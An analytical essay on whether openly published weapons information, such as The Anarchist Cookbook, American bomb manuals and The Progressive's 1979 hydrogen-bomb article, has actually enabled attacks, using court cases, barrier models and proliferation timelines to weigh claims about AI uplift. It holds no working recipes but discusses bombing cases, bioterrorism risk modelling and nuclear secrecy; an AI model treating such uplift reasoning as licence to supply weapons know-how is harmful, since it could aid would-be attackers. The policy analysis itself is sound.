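# Published weapons information and the attack record: what past cases show about knowledge as a barrier

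## The argument from free information, and how to test it

Instructions for making weapons have circulated openly for decades in underground manuals, magazines, scientific journals and, since the 1990s, on websites. They cover homemade bombs, poisons, firearms and even the general workings of the hydrogen bomb. People have repeatedly warned that new ways of spreading these instructions would lead to attacks. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, US Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. The version Congress eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe the bill's history in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.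 In the 2000s the worry shifted to biology. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, which lists this worry among the field's "myths", quotes a 2008 article about the prospect of "practically anybody with an average IQ" creating new organisms in a garage.

Some attacks did come. Homemade bombs of the kind that troubled Congress had already killed hundreds of people, as Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out when it set the 1990s debate beside the newer one about AI. But the garage plagues and terrorist atom bombs never arrived, and serious attacks of any kind were much rarer than the warnings implied. Many people now draw a lesson from this for AI systems that can explain how weapons work. Their argument runs:

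1. Weapons instructions have been public for a long time.
2. Few serious attacks followed.
3. So a lack of knowledge is not what holds attackers back.
4. So making knowledge easier to get, including through AI, changes little.

The first two lines are claims about the past and are broadly right. The problems begin with the third, because several quite different histories could have led to the same short list of attacks.

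### Who argues this, and who rejects it

Few people defend all four lines of the argument at once. They usually defend one or two and leave the rest unstated. John Mueller, a political scientist known for his scepticism about nuclear terrorism, comes close to defending all four in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism*. He observes that terrorists since 2001 have stuck to conventional methods and have rarely tried even a gas bomb, including in Iraq, where "the technology is hardly much of a secret". The forum post *Propaganda or Science* applies a "substitutionary principle" to AI, under which a language model is evidence of added danger only if it can provide information that people could not get by other means. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise the barriers that remain. They write that AI may lower some information barriers, "but bioattacks depend on many downstream steps", such as getting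 materials and equipment and having the practical know-how to use them. They want governments to strengthen defences at those steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, before restricting AI companies.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the argument from free information. He recalls sceptics saying in 2023 that everything an attacker needed was already on Google. "It was never true," he writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, because certain key steps and a great deal of practical know-how were missing. Roger Brent, Greg McKelvey and Jason Matheny, the last two of the RAND Corporation, dispute the argument that other barriers will stop attackers. In a passage quoted by Hiebert in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, they concede that some people lack the right laboratory, but say "those barriers are falling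 apart". More than 100 researchers have backed controls on certain infectious-disease datasets, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Such controls make sense only if some knowledge is still worth withholding. According to *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), several AI companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices building biological weapons.

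Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian take a middle position in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*. "Much of this information already exists online," they write, and untrained attackers often fail through stress, inexperience or bad logistics, which a chatbot can't fix. Yet they expect a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers, and they think it matters. Their position is awkward if the four-line argument is sound, but it may be sensible if that argument is wrong.

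### What "knowledge" and "barrier" mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "barrier" for several things. A knowledge barrier is whatever an attacker must know or be able to do before making and using a weapon. It consists of explicit knowledge, which people can write down and others can follow, like a recipe, and tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing or from a teacher, like a baker's ability to tell by touch when dough is ready. A materials barrier is the difficulty of getting the substances, parts, equipment or organisms. An execution barrier is the difficulty of building, testing, hiding, transporting and using the weapon without failure or arrest.

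A barrier is binding if removing it, with all else unchanged, would lead to more or worse attacks. By analogy, for a baker who has a good recipe, skill and ingredients but no oven, the lack of an oven is the binding barrier, and a second cookbook would not help.

These distinctions already weaken the argument. Its first line is about explicit knowledge, which is what manuals and websites contain, but its third line is about knowledge in general. If a lack of tacit skill had stopped people all along, the past would look much as it does, with instructions everywhere and few working weapons, even though knowledge was a very strong barrier. Amodei's concern about AI is also about this kind of skill. He fears a system that, unlike a static page, walks an ordinary person through a long process and helps fix what goes wrong, roughly as technical support does for someone with a broken computer.

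Researchers disagree about how much of the barrier is tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the evidence, concludes from controlled laboratory studies that tacit knowledge and physical execution are still substantial barriers. It also cites a later analysis, which argues that people overstate the role of tacit knowledge.

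The substitutionary principle has a related weakness, because it considers only whether the information exists somewhere else. Attacks depend on how many of the people who want a weapon become able to make one, and that number can rise even if no new facts become available. Some people never find the right page, while others find it but do not understand it or cannot tell it from the wrong ones. The useful measure is therefore uplift, meaning the added chance of success, or added harm, that a source of help gives compared with what was already available, and a source can give uplift without containing anything new.

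### Two models of how barriers combine

That leaves the appeal to other barriers, and here a little arithmetic helps. Suppose an attacker must pass a knowledge step, a materials step and an execution step. The simplest model multiplies:

expected attacks = people with intent × chance of passing knowledge × chance of passing materials × chance of passing execution

In an invented example, 1,000 people intend to carry out an attack. Each has a 0.1 chance of having the knowledge, a 0.2 chance of getting the materials and a 0.1 chance of succeeding at the execution, so the expected number of attacks is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 2. If a new source of help raises the knowledge chance to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the expected number rises to 10. Attacks increase fivefold even though four in five would-be attackers still cannot get the materials and nine in ten of those who do still fail at the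 execution.

If the chance of getting the materials is only 0.001, the same improvement in knowledge raises the expected number of attacks from 0.01 to 0.05, still a factor of five. If these figures are yearly, attacks go from one a century to one every twenty years. That increase matters very little for pipe bombs but is very serious for a weapon that causes an epidemic.

The other model counts only the hardest step. Expected attacks equal the number of people with intent times the smallest of the three chances. In the first set of numbers, the smallest chance is 0.1. It stays at 0.1 when knowledge improves because the chance of successful execution is still 0.1, so the model gives 100 attacks both before and after.

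| 1,000 people with intent | Knowledge chance rises | Attacks if the steps multiply | Attacks if only the hardest step counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials 0.2, execution 0.1 | from 0.1 to 0.5 | 2 to 10 | 100 to 100 |
| Materials 0.001, execution 0.1 | from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 1 to 1 |
| Materials 0.2, execution 0.1 | from 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 10 | 10 to 100 |

The same inputs give 2 attacks in one model and 100 in the other because the models make different assumptions about who passes which step. Multiplying assumes the steps are independent, so a person who has the knowledge is no more likely than anyone else to get the materials. The hardest-step model assumes that anyone who can pass the hardest step can also pass all the easier ones. Under that assumption, the 100 people who could carry out an attack already had the knowledge, and a better manual helps only people who then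 fail at another step.

Other barriers remain in every row of the table. They make knowledge irrelevant only in the hardest-step model, and only when some other step is at least as hard as the knowledge step. In the bottom row, knowledge starts as the hardest step, and improving it produces ten times as many attacks before execution becomes the limit. So the objection that "they would still need the materials" is not enough without evidence that the people who gain the knowledge could never have got the materials.

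Both models have serious research behind them. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) model a biological attack as a chain of steps attempted by a few powerful actors and a great many weak ones. An actor's chance of completing each step rises steeply with the actor's power. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds, because anyone powerful enough to complete it will almost certainly complete the easier ones. The hardest-step model is therefore roughly a version of this chain in which one step is much harder than the rest. In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) thinks this is true of engineered agents capable of global catastrophe. One step is "massively more difficult than all others", on this view, so progress on the earlier ones changes little about who could succeed. If so, this is a real defence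 of the free-information argument for that class of weapon, but not for bombs or poisons.

The most famous sceptical chain supports the other model, in which the probabilities of the steps are multiplied. Mueller describes nuclear terrorism as a long series of hurdles that a group must clear in sequence and, as Kwok reports, draws on Michael Levi's count of 20 steps, where failure at any one ends the plot. Each step may be possible while the whole is close to impossible. If each of the 20 steps had an even chance, about one plot in a million would succeed. At 0.9 per step, it would be about one in eight. Such a model can support the claim that the total risk is tiny, if the inputs are low enough, but not the claim that making one step easier has no effect. Its result is also very sensitive to inputs that nobody has measured. The Belfer Center's *Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* disputes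 Mueller's claim that the chance of a terrorist atomic bomb is "vanishingly small", and Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites Mueller and the nuclear analyst Matthew Bunn as having used similar models and reached wildly different answers.

Righetti, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, also built a multiplying model, using real estimates, of a lone attacker who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. It combines the number of people at different levels of training, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who would be caught or stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack takes off and the deaths if it does. Righetti then supposes that an AI system enables a further 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning. The number of people able to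 do it rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to about 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent, at least partly because Righetti assumes that the newly capable are less inclined to try than biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience. The risk rises even though almost nobody in the model wants to do this and four in five attacks fail to take off. The numbers deserve little weight, since the range around that 1 percent runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, but the model's structure is hard to object to.

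Two things complicate treating the steps as separate. Knowledge can affect the other steps, since an attacker can also learn how to avoid arrest. The other barriers also change over time, which changes how much knowledge matters. In the worked example, better knowledge adds 8 attacks when the chance of getting the materials is 0.2, but only 0.04 when it is 0.001. If Brent, McKelvey and Matheny are right that the physical barriers are breaking down, the same knowledge that was nearly harmless in 1995 could be quite useful to an attacker now.

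### Four questions for every case

Determining which model fits a given weapon requires looking at particular manuals, articles and attackers and asking the same questions about each, because the answer cannot be calculated.

1. Was the information correct and complete? If it was wrong or left out the hard part, its readers never had the knowledge, and the lack of attacks is no evidence that knowledge fails to bind. Public accounts of nuclear weapons may be like this. Mueller quotes Stephen Younger, a former head of weapons research at Los Alamos, saying that none is detailed enough for "the confident assembly of a real nuclear explosive".

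2. How many people wanted to use it? With nobody in the first term of the equation, the answer is zero however good the manual. Guns and several types of bomb account for over 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to CSIS, and groups that already have something reliable seldom gamble on something new. Amodei adds that the people with the skill to release a plague tend to have careers and a lot to lose, so that ability and motive rarely meet in one person. Help that supplies the ability to people who already have the motive would change that.

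3. What happened to those who tried? The attack record, meaning the known attempts, failures, foiled plots and completed attacks after information became public, is most useful where it shows the point at which people got stuck. It also shows whether anyone made causal use of the information, which means use without which the attack would have failed, been weaker or not been tried. A manual on a bomber's shelf is not enough to establish that.

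4. What else stood in their way? A would-be poisoner who follows a correct text and fails for want of one ingredient has run into a materials barrier, and better instructions might not have helped. Someone who has everything on the bench and cannot make the process work has run into tacit knowledge. It matters, too, whether the obstacle is still there. A barrier that stopped people in 1980 protects nobody today if the missing item now comes by post.

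## The Anarchist Cookbook and American bomb manuals

*The Anarchist Cookbook* is the best-known weapons manual in the United States. William Powell wrote it at 19, soon after finishing high school, in anger at the Vietnam War. In a later note, excerpted in Mental Floss' *Anarchist Cookbook Author*, Powell dated the writing to 1968 and part of 1969. He found the material in declassified military documents, Army field guides and insurrectionist pamphlets at the New York Public Library, according to Newsday's *William Powell, author of The Anarchist Cookbook*. Gabriel Thompson, in a Harper's article excerpted by Longreads (2015), calls most of the book "a cut-and-paste creation".

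Lyle Stuart, a publisher of racy and unconventional books, launched *The Anarchist Cookbook* at a press conference in February 1971, where a heckler set off a firecracker. The book became a bestseller, with more than 2 million copies sold, according to *William Powell, author who later renounced his notorious volume 'The Anarchist Cookbook'* (Langer, 2017).

*The legacy of William Powell and The Anarchist Cookbook* (2017), an Oxford University Press blog post by a scholar of such manuals, states that nothing in the book was new. The book should therefore have been harmless under the substitutionary principle, which counts information as dangerous only if it is otherwise unavailable. But Powell gathered scattered material into one volume that reached two million buyers, few of whom would have spent months with Army field guides. Whether that made any attack possible depends on what readers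 with violent plans did with the book.

It also depends on whether the instructions worked. The same post calls the book's do-it-yourself ideas "unreliable". FBI reviewers in the 1970s thought much of the book inaccurate but judged the explosives chapter correct in most respects. Both views could be right, since a procedure with nine correct steps and one wrong one is mostly accurate but can still blow off a beginner's hand. Powell wrote in the book that this chapter would "kill and maim more people than all the rest put together", because people refuse to take things seriously.

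Powell went on to work in schools around the world and turned against the book. Since 2000 its Amazon listing has carried an author's note rejecting the idea that "violence is an acceptable means to bring about political change", as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *William Powell, author who later renounced his notorious volume The Anarchist Cookbook* (2017). In December 2013, after a school shooting in Colorado, he told NBC News that keeping the book in print was no longer "responsible or defensible", as Truthdig's *‘Anarchist Cookbook’ Author Wants Book Pulled From Print* reported. He could not withdraw it because he did not own the copyright. He died in 2016. His regret is not evidence of what readers did, though journalists tend to tell this as a story of guilt over deaths.

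### The manuals before it and around it

In 1886 someone threw a bomb at police during a labour rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago. At the trial of the anarchists charged over the attack, the judge admitted into evidence *The Science of Revolutionary Warfare*, a manual by the anarchist Johann Most that had allegedly instructed the bombers. Ann Larabee's history of popular weapons manuals, *The Wrong Hands* (2015), begins with this trial, according to *The History of Do-It-Yourself Weapons and Explosives Manuals in America* (Anderson, 2016). Nobody ever identified the bomber, so it was impossible to show what that person had read.

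Anderson writes that Larabee's main subject is the long argument over whether to permit such books, more than their use. That focus fits their writers' motives. According to the Oxford University Press post, most of the popular manuals were meant to show that a writer in a democracy can explain how to build a bomb and get away with it.

By the 1990s the Cookbook was one of many bomb-making manuals. In a study for Congress, the U.S. Department of Justice (1997) reported that a cursory search of one library's holdings found at least 50 publications substantially devoted to making bombs. The department also listed works for soldiers, engineers and farmers that would be equally useful to a bomber, including a 1918 guide to clearing land. A single website offered more than 110 bomb-making texts.

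Because so many manuals were available, a bomber may have needed a manual without needing the Cookbook in particular. Evidence that one title made no difference therefore does not show that written instructions make no difference.

### The bomb in the Grand Central locker

The deadliest attack that a traceable source links to the book is the bombing tied to the hijacking of TWA Flight 355. On September 10, 1976, five supporters of Croatian independence, led by Zvonko Bušić, hijacked the plane on its way from New York to Chicago and forced the crew to fly to Paris. Bušić had also left a bomb in a locker at Grand Central Station and told the authorities where to find it. The bomb killed a New York police officer who was trying to defuse it. Judge Lumbard (1978) sets out these facts in *U.S. v. Busic*, the appeals court opinion upholding the convictions. Boing Boing (2015) repeats the usual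 claim that the bomb came from a recipe in the Cookbook, and adds that the explosion injured three other people.

The best source for that claim is the bomber, Bušić. His memoir chapter, *September 1976 Hijacking of TWA Plane*, calls the Cookbook "the main handbook for making the bomb". Much of the chapter is self-justification, and Bušić suspects that intelligence agencies were involved in the officer's death, but he had no obvious reason to invent the detail about the Cookbook. He also recalls, less reliably, that prosecutors accused his wife of tearing pages out of the book in a library, when she had only photocopied them. The FBI (2017) file on Bušić describes agents tracing library photocopies and missing pages, but the copies they matched came from an aircraft reference work and a volume of federal statutes, so he may have confused one book with another.

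This counts as admitted use, but it is harder to judge whether the book made a difference. FBI agents spent weeks tracing a batch of commercially made dynamite, which suggests that Bušić did not make the explosive himself and that the book could have helped only with assembly. He could also have got that help elsewhere, since he describes one of the other hijackers as the most knowledgeable of them about explosives. But he also says that he kept the real bomb secret even from his wife, and that the devices on the plane were fakes. A manual may have been useful to him because he could learn from it without telling a teacher what he was doing.

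### Other admitted uses

*Books as Contraband* (Breinholt, 2018) collects American court cases that mention the Cookbook. In the clearest case of use, a Nevada court convicted Robert John Collins over a destructive device mailed to a state trooper's home. An accomplice testified that the two men had built three devices from the Cookbook's instructions before they mailed one. They got explicit knowledge from the book and then gained some tacit knowledge by practising.

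John W. Rogers, whom a Chicago jury convicted of possessing an unregistered firearm, said he had relied on The Anarchist Cookbook when modifying the weapon. The Justice Department's list of federal cases includes two bombers, one who had read the Cookbook and another who had consulted it along with other texts. In a 1983 Michigan murder case, police found that Stephen Adams had underlined a paragraph in the book on how to strangle someone. Breinholt asks whether anyone could call the book irrelevant to crimes like these. It was plainly relevant as evidence of what Adams was thinking about, but it explains almost nothing about how he was able to kill, because strangling takes almost no special knowledge.

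Bombers also learned from publications that weren't written as manuals. A suspect in Topeka, Kansas, admitted building devices from a description in a popular magazine's story about the hunt for the man who killed a federal judge with a bomb.

### Cases with a copy of the book and nothing more

Many of the other links consist of a copy that investigators found somewhere near a suspect.

| Defendant | Crime | Connection with the Cookbook | Source |
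|---|---|---|---|
| Walter Leroy Moody Jr. | Killed a federal judge and a lawyer with bombs | Investigators found a copy at his home | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Ray and Cecilia Lampley | Began building a bomb in 1995, with one accomplice | Agents recovered a copy, but the group had followed other manuals | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Randy Ellis | Received stolen explosives | Prosecutors put the book before the jury, and an appeals court reversed the conviction | Breinholt |
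| Michael Carneal, aged 14 | Shot three students dead at a Kentucky school in 1997 | The school had confiscated a copy after he sold parts of it at a dollar a page | Breinholt |
| Calvin McKelton | Murdered his girlfriend | Police found a copy in her bedroom, and prosecutors never showed that it was his | Breinholt |
| Frank Giese | Conspired in the 1973 bombing of two recruiting offices | A witness placed it in "the group's library", but prosecutors could not connect Giese to it | Breinholt |

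The Lampley case is the most instructive of these. The group was working from written instructions, but not from the Cookbook, which the FBI found in a bomb-maker's house. A journalist who knew only about that find would naturally have blamed the wrong text. The instructions had taken the group as far as preparing the main explosive and attempting a detonator when agents arrested them, and the execution barrier had kept them from getting further.

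Carneal used guns, and Ellis had explosives that someone else had stolen. Neither crime required anything the book teaches.

Other links have even less evidence behind them. News reports and commentators have tied the Cookbook to Timothy McVeigh, who bombed Oklahoma City, to the Columbine High School shooters and to Jared Loughner, who shot Representative Gabrielle Giffords. Oxford University Press' post says these crimes "do not directly involve the book at all" and calls the claim that the book was an actual source of such murders "a complete falsehood". Anderson, by contrast, says the book played an important instructional role in the political violence of the 1960s and 1970s, and names the Weather Underground, a radical group that carried out bombings. But the book came out in 1971, so it cannot have taught anyone in the 1960s, and Anderson names no attack in which the group used it.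 The claim may be partly right for the 1970s, but without a case it is no better supported than the other rumours.

The title has also become a generic name. Breinholt describes a 2010 raid in which an officer found a quite different book and called it an "anarchist cookbook". An unknown share of the Cookbook's reputation therefore probably comes from other manuals.

### What the Justice Department counted

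Congress requested the 1997 study to learn how far published instructions were being used in terrorism. The study's most specific evidence came from the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms, which reported that between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered bomb-making literature that the suspects were said to have got from the internet.

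That comes to about three cases a year. The figure could understate how often bombers used manuals, because it leaves out printed books and any literature that suspects threw away or investigators missed. It could also overstate their use, because recovering a text doesn't show that anyone followed it. The dates are also a little odd, because few households had internet access before the mid-1990s. Either the cases cluster at the end of the period, or agents used the word loosely for any text that came off a computer.

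The study also highlights an FBI finding that bombing incidents in the United States rose almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994. The FBI had not tried to link this rise to the spread of manuals, and the Justice Department wrote that it had "no empirical data" on what part of it, if any, was due to instructions. The Cookbook alone does not explain the timing well, since it had been on sale for 13 years when the rise began. Neither does the web, which ordinary people could not use for most of the decade. More manuals might have contributed, but so might many other things, and a national total is not enough to separate their effects.

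Officials nevertheless expected published instructions to keep playing "a significant role" in attacks. They based this on individual cases, some of which were quite weak evidence. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, for example, investigators found copied American manuals in the possession of people connected with the crime, and the study infers from this that the plotters consulted them. Other cases, including two involving the poison ricin, were plots that ended before anyone was attacked.

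In August 1996, two boys aged 11 and 14 in North Attleboro, Massachusetts, were badly burned in a kitchen while following incendiary instructions from the internet. This is one of the better-documented cases in which published instructions made a causal difference, although it involved no attack. The boys were very unlikely to have come up with the procedure on their own. The same month, a member of an online newsgroup complained of nearly losing both arms after trying a posted recipe. Another member replied that he should "quit sniveling" and not cook at home next time. In both cases, people had explicit instructions and were willing to try them, but were stopped by injury or the fear of it, and a patient teacher would have helped them much more than a second recipe.

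### Why owning the book is weak evidence

The Justice Department argued that possession of a manual is often "strong circumstantial evidence" that a suspect used it. This is reasonable when the suspect has a half-built bomb that matches the text, but much less reasonable as a general rule for judging what manuals cause.

People usually become interested in explosives before they buy books about them, and a few of those people also plant bombs. The Cookbook would therefore turn up in bombers' homes even if none of them had learned anything from it. As an invented example, suppose that half of all bombers own the book, and so do half of all harmless explosives hobbyists. Finding a copy would then do nothing to distinguish a bomber from a hobbyist. Investigators could learn something from ownership only if they knew how common it was among similar people who never attacked anyone, and they don't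 know this because nobody searches those people's homes.

Police also look specifically for this book. Breinholt found no American court opinion that objected to officers seizing it during a raid, so copies in suspects' homes reliably enter the record. Other sources of a bomber's knowledge, such as a chemistry textbook or an uncle who worked in a quarry, are easier to overlook.

Judges have been more cautious than the Justice Department about what owning the book proves. In the Ellis case, the Ninth Circuit appeals court held that possession of the Cookbook was "simply not relevant" to whether the defendant had knowingly received stolen explosives, and that jurors were likely to react to it emotionally. In the Rogers case, the Seventh Circuit allowed prosecutors to show the jury the book's construction plans, because having instructions for the crime made it more likely that the defendant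 had committed it. But the court insisted that prosecutors must not treat ownership of seditious literature as a reason to convict.

Trials rarely produce evidence on whether the defendant could have built the weapon without the book, because the jury has to decide whether the defendant built it, not whether the book was necessary. This is true even when the defendant admits having followed the text.

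The record can also understate the Cookbook's role. A bomber who learned everything from it and then kept quiet would appear as a case of possession or not at all, so the admitted uses are a minimum.

### Two million copies and a handful of bombers

Four people or groups in the court cases above and Bušić's memoir used explosives and, by their own account or a court's, had followed, read or consulted the Cookbook: Bušić, Collins and his accomplice, and the two bombers on the Justice Department's list. With 2 million copies sold, that gives a rough base rate of one case for every 500,000 copies.

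That is certainly too low, since neither Breinholt nor the Justice Department was trying to make a complete count. If they missed nine cases in ten, there would be 40 cases, or one per 50,000 copies. If they missed 99 in 100, there would be 400, or one per 5,000. The number of readers also differs from the number of copies sold, because some buyers never opened the book and other people read photocopies or downloads that don't appear in sales figures. Even with these corrections, almost nobody who gets hold of the book bombs anyone.

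The low rate could come from a lack of intent or from readers' failure to make the instructions work. Oxford University Press' post gives both explanations, saying that only a handful out of millions will ever try the instructions in such manuals, "and almost never effectively". It gives no count of attempts, which is needed to determine how much of the low rate is due to lack of intent and how much to faulty instructions or poor execution.

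The base rate also cannot show whether the attackers needed the book. With the middle figure of 40 cases, it is one attack per 50,000 copies. Without the Cookbook and everything like it, there would still have been 40 attacks if all the bombers had worked out an equally good bomb some other way, but 20 if half of them had given up or failed. The base rate is compatible with both possibilities because it is calculated from readers, nearly all of whom are harmless, while the question of need concerns only the few who attacked.

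Testing whether a lack of instructions prevents bombings would require comparing people who wanted to bomb something and had instructions with people who wanted to just as much but had none. The second group barely appears in the record, because someone who gave up in 1965 for lack of a manual left no wreckage or court file.

Judging by the available evidence, most people who used the Cookbook could probably have replaced it with another text, because so many were available. Written instructions in general seem to have mattered more. Collins, the Lampleys, the Topeka suspect and the two burned boys all worked from a text, and it is hard to see what the boys, at least, could have used instead.

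### The 1999 law

Senator Feinstein's proposal took four years to become law. The Senate approved it in 1995, but negotiators from the two chambers replaced it with the Justice Department study. The Senate added the proposal to defence bills in each of the next two years, and negotiators removed it both times. The department's report then helped it pass. The report explained that existing law on aiding and abetting applied only if the helper shared the criminal's purpose and the crime took place.

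The resulting provision, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), dates from 1999. *Bomb-Making Online* (Congressional Research Service, 2003) describes the two offences it creates, both of which cover teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about how to make or use explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. The first applies when the person intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence, and the second when the person knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for one. Either carries up to 20 years in prison.

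A publisher who sells a manual to the general public, with no criminal purpose and no particular criminal in mind, would ordinarily commit neither offence. This limit was deliberate, as Feinstein had said she did not want to stop legitimate publication, such as an encyclopaedia's entry on explosives. The First Amendment would also have made a general ban very difficult to defend.

That makes the law's effect on attacks hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service's review covers the law's elements, passage, constitutional basis and related offences, but has no section on whether bombings changed afterwards. Counting bombings before and after 1999 would not isolate the law's effect, since other things also changed in those years. Because the law left the manuals in circulation, even a careful study would test only the effect of deterring people from coaching bombers. It could not show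 how many bombers would have failed without a manual.

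## The Progressive's hydrogen-bomb article

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb, the kind that destroyed Hiroshima, to set off nuclear fusion, and can be many times more powerful. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced together his account from interviews and unclassified literature. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that American security did not rest on "an oppressive and ineffective system of secrecy".

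The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the start without anyone having to classify it, even if a reporter works it out from library books. The Act could therefore apply to Morland's article even though he had never seen a classified document.

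Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, temporarily blocked the article on March 9, 1979, and issued a preliminary injunction on March 26. In his opinion, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, he wrote that he knew of no earlier American case in which a court had restrained a publication in this way (Warren, 1979). Before issuing the injunction, he urged the two sides to try mediation, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. The federation had warned that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, and one later arose over the H5N1 flu papers of 2012.

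While the injunction was in force, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn, identifying published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to a case history from Middle Tennessee State University. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator, which a newspaper also printed. The government dropped its case, an appeals court lifted the injunction, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979.

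The lawsuit probably spread more information than it suppressed. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his co-author Graham Spinardi argue in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* that the case drew attention to the article and in effect officially confirmed some of Morland's guesses. Before the case, a foreign physicist would have had to wonder whether a freelance journalist had got it right. Then Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had led the theorists at wartime Los Alamos, declared in an affidavit for the government that the manuscript correctly described the essentials, despite several technical errors. That assurance could be as useful as the article itself to a weapons programme choosing between competing ideas.

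### What the two sides predicted

The government's witnesses expected the article to speed up the spread of hydrogen bombs. Bethe believed that it would "substantially hasten" their development by countries that did not have them, according to affidavit excerpts that the magazine published in May 1979 as *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Secretary of Defense Harold Brown also predicted an increase in proliferation or the risk of it. According to another government affidavit, the countries that had hydrogen bombs had taken between two and nine years to develop them after their first fission explosion, long enough that a good hint could save time.

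Defence witnesses, several of them physicists at the government's own laboratories, replied that the hint was already public. They thought a competent physicist could reach Morland's conclusions "not within years, but within hours" from an encyclopedia article by Edward Teller, one of the hydrogen bomb's inventors. They also argued that the conclusions would be of little help, since Morland's article had none of the detail that a country would need to manufacture a weapon.

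If the first reply is right and any physicist could work out the idea in a few hours, the article gave no uplift to anyone who had a physicist. The second reply allows that the idea might be new to some readers and relies instead on the other barriers.

Warren partly accepted the second reply. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, because it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he thought the article might let a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example came from the late 1930s, when French physicists working on the chain reaction left a point out of their equations and nobody noticed for about a year, even though the point seemed elementary.

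Warren was less convincing when he used the nuclear equivalent of the attack record. He asked, in effect, why only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test if the information was so easy to get. He was reversing the argument from free information, taking the small number of countries as a sign that knowledge was the obstacle. The number alone cannot show that, because every mainstream hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, and in 1979 hardly any country outside the five had one.

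Warren's reasoning did not depend on the prediction being probable. It rested on a "disparity of risk": a wrong ruling against the magazine would damage free speech, while a wrong ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The absence of a nuclear war since then doesn't show that he weighed the risk badly, but it is relevant to Bethe's more ordinary prediction about speed.

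### Hydrogen bombs before and after the article

The five states that Warren counted had all tested hydrogen bombs by 1968, according to MacKenzie, before *The Progressive* published its article in 1979. Two more countries have since claimed to have a hydrogen bomb, India in 1998 and North Korea in 2016.

| Country | First fission test | First hydrogen-bomb test, or claim of one | Years between |
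|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | 1952 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 1953 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 1968 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 1967 | 3 |
| India | 1974 | 1998 (claimed) | 24 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 2016 (claimed) | 10 |

Both later claims are open to some doubt. Foreign seismologists doubted that India's device had been as powerful as announced, and K. Santhanam, a senior Indian defence scientist who had worked on the tests, said in 2009 that it had fallen short. Outside analysts also doubted North Korea's 2016 claim, but found its much larger explosion of September 2017 consistent with a hydrogen bomb. Pakistan tested fission weapons in 1998 without claiming to have a hydrogen bomb, and Israel has never disclosed what nuclear weapons it has.

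India and North Korea, the two countries that could have read Morland's article, took longer than any of the five that could not. That would be surprising if a published outline of the idea were a large part of the work. It doesn't prove that the article was useless, because India went 24 years without a second test for largely political reasons, and North Korea is poor and under sanctions. If the article saved either of them six months, the table would not show it.

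There is also no public evidence that either country used the article, but this is weak evidence that they did not, because weapons laboratories do not disclose what their staff read. By the time of the Indian test, much other material on the subject was also public. During the lawsuit, a student working for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed 1956 report on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where it had been placed after officials declassified it by mistake. MacKenzie notes that by the late 1980s an illustrated coffee-table book discussed the subject in detail.

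The most valuable piece of information was probably that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and that had been public since 1952. The Americans had spent years unsure whether any design would work. The next four countries could all start out confident that one would, and three of them went from fission to fusion faster than the United States had.

### A mistake that identified its source

Someone did copy from Morland's article, or from something based on it, to make a colour drawing of an American warhead. The drawing appeared in a 1999 report on Chinese espionage by a US House of Representatives committee under Christopher Cox. Sam Cohen, a retired weapons designer who had invented the neutron bomb, called it "an extremely useful blueprint" for Pakistan or India. But in Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Twenty Years After* (1999), Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists observed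 that the drawing seemed to contain little more than *The Progressive* had printed twenty years earlier, including at least one of Morland's original errors.

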